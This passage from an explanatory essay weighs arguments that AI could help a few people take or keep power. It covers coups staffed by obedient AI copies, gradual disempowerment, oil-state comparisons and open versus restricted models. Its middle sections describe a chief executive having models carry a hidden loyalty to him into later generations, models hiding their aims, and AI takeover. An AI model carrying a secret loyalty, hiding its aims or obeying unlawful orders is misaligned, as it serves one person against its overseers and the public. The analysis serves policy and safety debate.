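Agents could already check fingerprints and documents, but those checks require some cooperation or physical contact. The app lets them try to identify a stranger in the street in seconds. Congress gave these agencies the job of enforcing immigration law, so using AI for it isn't in itself a way of holding on to political power. Using AI to identify protesters would be much closer to the Chinese case. Some observers of immigration raids have alleged that agents scanned their faces, but those claims are less well documented than the app itself.

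AI can also weaken the records that courts use to hold agents to account. In a November 2025 ruling on the use of force in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis noted that an agent had given ChatGPT several images and a brief description of an encounter and asked it to write the narrative for a report. She wrote that this practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why some reports didn't match body-camera footage.

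### Who gets the most capable models

Companies and officials can also gain power by deciding who may use an advanced model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave some organisations a practical advantage over others. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

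Anthropic defended the restriction as a head start for defenders. If Mythos found 100 flaws in a widely used program and the program's developers fixed 80 before attackers had a similar tool, attackers would have 20 of them left to exploit. Everyone who used the program would benefit. But a hospital with its own unusual software would gain little unless someone with access to Mythos chose to examine that software. Critics such as Huang see arrangements like this as gatekeeping by a company that trusts only itself.

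The restriction is documented, and its effect on security is plausible. People dispute whether Anthropic also wanted influence, but it gained some, because a government cannot easily shun a company whose model it needs. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings while defending the supply chain label in court.

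Government officials have also decided who may use AI models. In June, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic's Fable model from spreading, overriding the company's own choice of customers. An elected government has a better claim to make that decision than a chief executive, but this one had just punished Anthropic for disagreeing with it. Officials with wide discretion over who may use a model could reward friendly companies and countries.

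Software companies have long told selected partners about security flaws before announcing them publicly, which gives those partners a few weeks' advantage on each flaw. A model like Mythos lets its users look for new flaws in other people's software, and their advantage lasts as long as others don't have the model. Competition is the main check on this advantage, but it is weaker if developers keep their best models secret.

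## Arguments that AI could let a few people take or keep power

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce what the state taxes. Those people can refuse, strike, desert or warn the ruler's opponents, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI could do most of their work, people would lose leverage that they rarely notice they have.

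Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or warning the government. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the plotter needs only three officers, the chance is 73 per cent. Suppose instead that copies of one AI model do all 20 jobs. The copies would tend to respond alike, so the plotter's chance would be closer to the 90 per cent for a single officer. But a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse in all 20 posts, so the outcome depends heavily on whom the AI obeys.

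Officers watch each other when deciding whether to back a coup, so a plotter who seems certain to win may persuade them all. Plotters needed supporters, but more than 200 coups still succeeded between 1950 and 2010. The need for supporters has protected mature democracies much better, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

### A coup with few human supporters

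In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the most direct danger, a coup carried out with the help of AI. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers. Their argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. In April 2025, they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems. Models have since become much better at hacking, as the tests of Mythos Preview showed, but nobody has demonstrated an AI that could replace an army or a civil service.

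One of the three risk factors Davidson and his co-authors identify is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. They don't expect this by default, because many people would object. But heads of state often command the army already, so they have a respectable reason to want machines that follow their orders, and officials might deploy those machines hastily in a crisis. Developers might also train a military system to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority, in which case it could carry out an illegal order.

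Another risk factor is hidden loyalty. A chief executive could have his company's AI build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. If the army eventually bought those models, they would serve him rather than the state. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its aims, but Davidson and his co-authors say such deception is still basic and easy to detect. The chief executive would also have to get rid of most of the engineers who might notice, which he can't do until AI can build its successor without them.

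The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to advanced AI. Developers already use their best models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research sped up greatly, a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage, and only a handful of executives or officials might be able to use it. This risk depends on one developer staying well ahead, which Goldstein and Salib think unlikely.

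To show how large the advantage could be, Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one developer could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800. Together, the copies would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. But the estimate assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, which nobody has shown. Even with billions of AI planners, a developer would also need factories, fuel and robots to hold a capital city.

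Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for each risk factor:

| Risk factor | Main safeguards | How they could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI workforce that obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law; divide control of military AI among several officials | In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law requires |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Have outsiders audit models, training data and code; use several developers for military AI | The auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they are inspecting |
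| Exclusive access to advanced AI | Disclose what internal models can do; share them with auditors, legislators and other companies | More users mean more chances of theft or misuse |

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues argue that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as a developer's terms of service, which a government can't change by itself. They add that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose.

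The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that a developer's terms of service offer limited protection, because a government can punish the developer or turn to suppliers with fewer objections. Using several suppliers makes a hidden loyalty in one model less dangerous, but it also lets a government choose the most obedient supplier. Terms of service would protect people much better if every developer had to include the same restrictions.

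Some readers of the coup report worried that its advice could be abused. For example, a president could say he fears a coup by an AI company as an excuse to put his own allies in charge of it. Others objected that a human dictator might be less bad than an AI takeover. Suppose a dictator would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is above 10 per cent, a human coup that prevented it would seem to be an improvement.

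That calculation assumes the coup would prevent an AI takeover, but it might make one easier. A plotter with few human allies has to trust AI with his weapons, and he can't ask people who oppose him to help control it. The 10 per cent figure is also arbitrary, since a dictatorship that AI made permanent could destroy far more. Some safeguards don't require choosing between the two risks, because an audit that looks for hidden loyalties in an AI may also find aims that nobody intended.

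### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone conspiring to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep the economy, culture and the state working roughly in their interests partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems can't work without them. For example, a customer can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because someone needs her work.

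Kulveit and his co-authors expect several pressures to weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that lets AI make decisions may beat a competitor that waits for human approval. Firms can copy an AI worker cheaply, but they must train each human worker, pay at least the minimum wage and make social security contributions. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make employers more dependent on AI. Companies could then use their profits to influence voters and legislators who might otherwise slow the change.

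People could grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5 per cent. If the human part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI part by 20 per cent, after 30 years people will spend about 80 per cent more but direct only 13 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

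The example works only if AI systems direct their part of the spending independently. If they obey human owners who can redirect them, power stays with people, though perhaps very few. The example therefore assumes that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise it effectively. Without that assumption, the argument is mainly about owners' growing share of income.

Even with that premise, it isn't quite an argument that a few people will gain power, because Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power concentrating in a small group from power passing to AI. In the second case, Altman and Amodei would eventually lose control along with everyone else, so their present power would be a poor guide to who ends up with it.

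*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a lot to assume, because the process would make most voters worse off or less influential, and they may resist it. American voters already limited what AI money could achieve in November 2026, and governments have stopped the spread of a model. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that resistance becomes harder as people's economic power shrinks. If so, resistance matters most early, and people still have nearly all their leverage.

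### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove the selfish reasons governments and companies have to invest in people. A government that relies on income tax benefits from building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, and a company that needs engineers benefits from treating them well. If AI did the work, both could make money without educating or employing anyone.

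Drago and Laine compare AI's effect with the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who gets his money from oil needs the wells, the roads to the port and the soldiers who guard them, but he doesn't need a prosperous population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it could replace soldiers and officials too, and because it won't run out.

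The evidence from oil states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

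Eibl and Hertog explain the difference partly by the threat of revolt, which can push a ruler to share money he would rather keep. This supports Drago and Laine more than it appears to, because if AI surveillance and armed drones made revolt hopeless, the next sultan would have less reason to share it. A ruler can also withdraw benefits once the danger has passed.

Norway is the clearest counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption when it found oil. In a wider study that *The Intelligence Curse* also cites, Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. On that evidence, money from AI would be most dangerous where institutions are already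 weak.

But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. No oil state has ever been able to manage with almost no human labour. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, is a poor test too, because its estimated $24 trillion of minerals are still in the ground and years of war have also kept its people poor.

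Retired people are also a problem for the theory. Most of them produce little that a government can tax, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, because they vote and because younger people expect to retire too. Elections give people power whether or not anyone needs their labour. Drago and Laine could reply that workers pay for those pensions and would strike if necessary to defend their parents. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect people in an economy without workers.

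Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when government revenue starts to look like an oil state's. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue. Such a shift would be a useful, measurable warning sign, but Norway's experience suggests we couldn't use it to predict how a government would treat its people.

### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that organisations will hand over most of their work to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but distinguish capability from power, the ability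 to change one's surroundings. They expect people to limit AI's power with audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs, and they expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

If they are right, rulers and employers will still need many people, though for different jobs. Those people would keep much of their leverage, and societies would have decades to protect the rest.

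Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for AI use are old. They cite an estimate that in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Some work has changed much faster than their comparison with electricity would suggest. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, although a software company can adopt AI without rebuilding a factory. Elsewhere, the payroll data show slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI but no general loss of work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better.

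Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer the most alarming part of the coup argument. But they list concentration of power, along with mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests. They think such harms could be extremely serious but probably not existential. Their essay is evidence that worry about concentrated power isn't limited to people who believe in superintelligence.

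In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified how much slow adoption can protect people. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers were abnormal. They answered that their argument about jobs had never covered misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt a tool.

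Slow adoption of AI would also delay coups that depend on taking over an automated army, because the army would have to automate first. It would do much less to stop a small group that had exclusive access to a very capable model and used it for hacking or political strategy.

In another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the job market of 2035, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Even if it does, that wouldn't show who will control AI.

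### From concentration to lasting control

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) also fears that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. But he thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom, and he calls the harmful outcome a tail risk, meaning it is extreme but unlikely. Drago and Laine think a similar outcome will happen by default.

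Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that either catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Someone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain how the powerful would do serious harm and why courts, elections, rivals and other means of correction would fail. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why people could never regain their influence.

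Measurements of concentration don't establish those further steps. Nvidia's share of the chip market shows that the company is very important to AI, but not that it could defy a court or cancel an election. Delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to take or keep power either, if people can still overrule or replace the AI.

Someone can find every step on a path to permanent control plausible and still think the outcome unlikely, because each extra step lowers the probability of the whole path. If a path has four steps, and each has a 60 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. That is still alarming for an outcome that nobody could reverse. These figures are invented, and there may be several paths, which could make the overall chance higher.

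Davidson and colleagues cover more of these steps than the others. They explain how a leader could stop depending on soldiers and why AI might help him stay in power indefinitely. Their weakest step is the assumption that institutions would widely deploy obedient AI before anyone put adequate safeguards in place. The weakest step in the argument about gradual disempowerment is the claim that it would be permanent, because people would have many years to notice and respond.

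### Restricting models or spreading them

People who agree that AI is dangerous can want opposite policies, because what reduces one danger may increase another. If only a few developers may build or hold the most capable models, criminals will find them harder to get, but those developers and the officials who supervise them will gain power that others can't match. Letting anyone download the models prevents any company from monopolising them, but governments then can't withdraw a model that turns out to help terrorists.

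Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance a year of misusing it or letting a criminal steal it. The chance of at least one such event in a year is about 5 per cent with five holders (1 − 0.99⁵) and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. But a would-be dictator with the only such model would face no organisation with an equally good one, whereas if 1,000 organisations had one, the other 999 could use theirs to stop him.

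The better policy depends on whether defenders can block an attack. When they can, spreading models may be safer, even though more people will try to misuse them. The number of attempts matters much more when a single success could kill millions, as with some biological weapons. A policy that suits cyberattacks may therefore be wrong for biology, and a model that can help with both is hard to regulate under either.

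Narayanan and Kapoor call the conflict "inescapable". They generally favour making models widely available and relying on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. This includes helping hospitals and power companies fix their software, and screening orders for dangerous biological materials. They worry that licences and bans on open-weight models would reduce competition and leave many organisations dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws.

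In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. That is truer of running a model than of training one. Anyone can copy a downloaded model, but training the best ones takes huge numbers of advanced chips, whose supply is extremely concentrated. Governments could therefore limit who trains frontier models more easily than who uses a model that is already public. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the benefit of such limits to last only months, because others soon catch up.

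They concede that a short restriction might give defenders time to prepare, which was Anthropic's justification for limiting access to Mythos Preview. But they think governments trying to make restrictions last would have to keep widening them, from open-weight models to paid access and perhaps the movement of researchers. They cite Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk as an example of the control they fear. They also admit that resilience requires the US government to pass laws, spend money and coordinate its agencies, which it often does badly.

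Someone who expects superintelligence will probably think resilience is not enough. If a single uncontrolled system could defeat all defences, letting thousands of organisations build one would be reckless, and central control might be worth the risk of tyranny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise, so they think central control creates a large danger to avoid a speculative one. Better evidence about what AI can do might settle part of this disagreement, but people would still differ over whether they trust their government more than they trust strangers with powerful tools.

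Davidson and colleagues would share planning and other general abilities as widely as possible, but limit the most dangerous ones to several companies, auditors and branches of government that can check one another. They advise against merging AI development into a single government project unless reducing other risks requires it. Even a project under perfect democratic control would give people in other countries no vote.

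Drago and Laine would instead protect the world against AI-enabled attacks first, partly because fear of such attacks drives the demand for central control. They would also get AI that helps people work into as many hands as possible, and make institutions more democratic. This plan is sensible if the protection arrives before dangerous models spread. Otherwise, governments may choose central control in an emergency, with little debate about who should have it.

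Spreading AI also wouldn't necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition pushes firms to replace people, and cheap, widely available models would increase that competition. Even if no company dominated AI, people could have less and less influence over what all the companies did.

### What the authors have to gain

Most people who make these arguments don't sell frontier models. Kulveit and colleagues work mainly at universities and research groups, and one also has a post at a British government research agency. Forethought is a research organisation, and Carvalho and Narayanan are academics. Their work is hard to explain as advertising for OpenAI or Anthropic, especially since Davidson and his co-authors name the leaders of AI developers among the people most likely to stage a coup.

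But people who work for non-profits can have interests of their own. Researchers need grants and readers, and a study of coups may attract both more easily than a study of procurement rules. Some donors to AI safety work also own shares in AI companies. Drago and Laine recommend building products that help people work, so a firm selling such products could use their warning in its advertising.

Some of the arguments also borrow from the companies. Davidson and his co-authors use Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Drago and Laine use chief executives' predictions to argue that human-level AI may be close. Insofar as these writers rely on such predictions, they could be spreading the companies' claims without meaning to, as the critics of criti-hype say. Anyone who distrusts the predictions has reason to give less weight to warnings that human-level AI will arrive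 soon.

Neither the explanation of why rulers need people nor the evidence from oil states comes from AI companies. A reader who thinks every chief executive is exaggerating can still conclude that replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers with obedient machines would be dangerous if someone eventually managed it.
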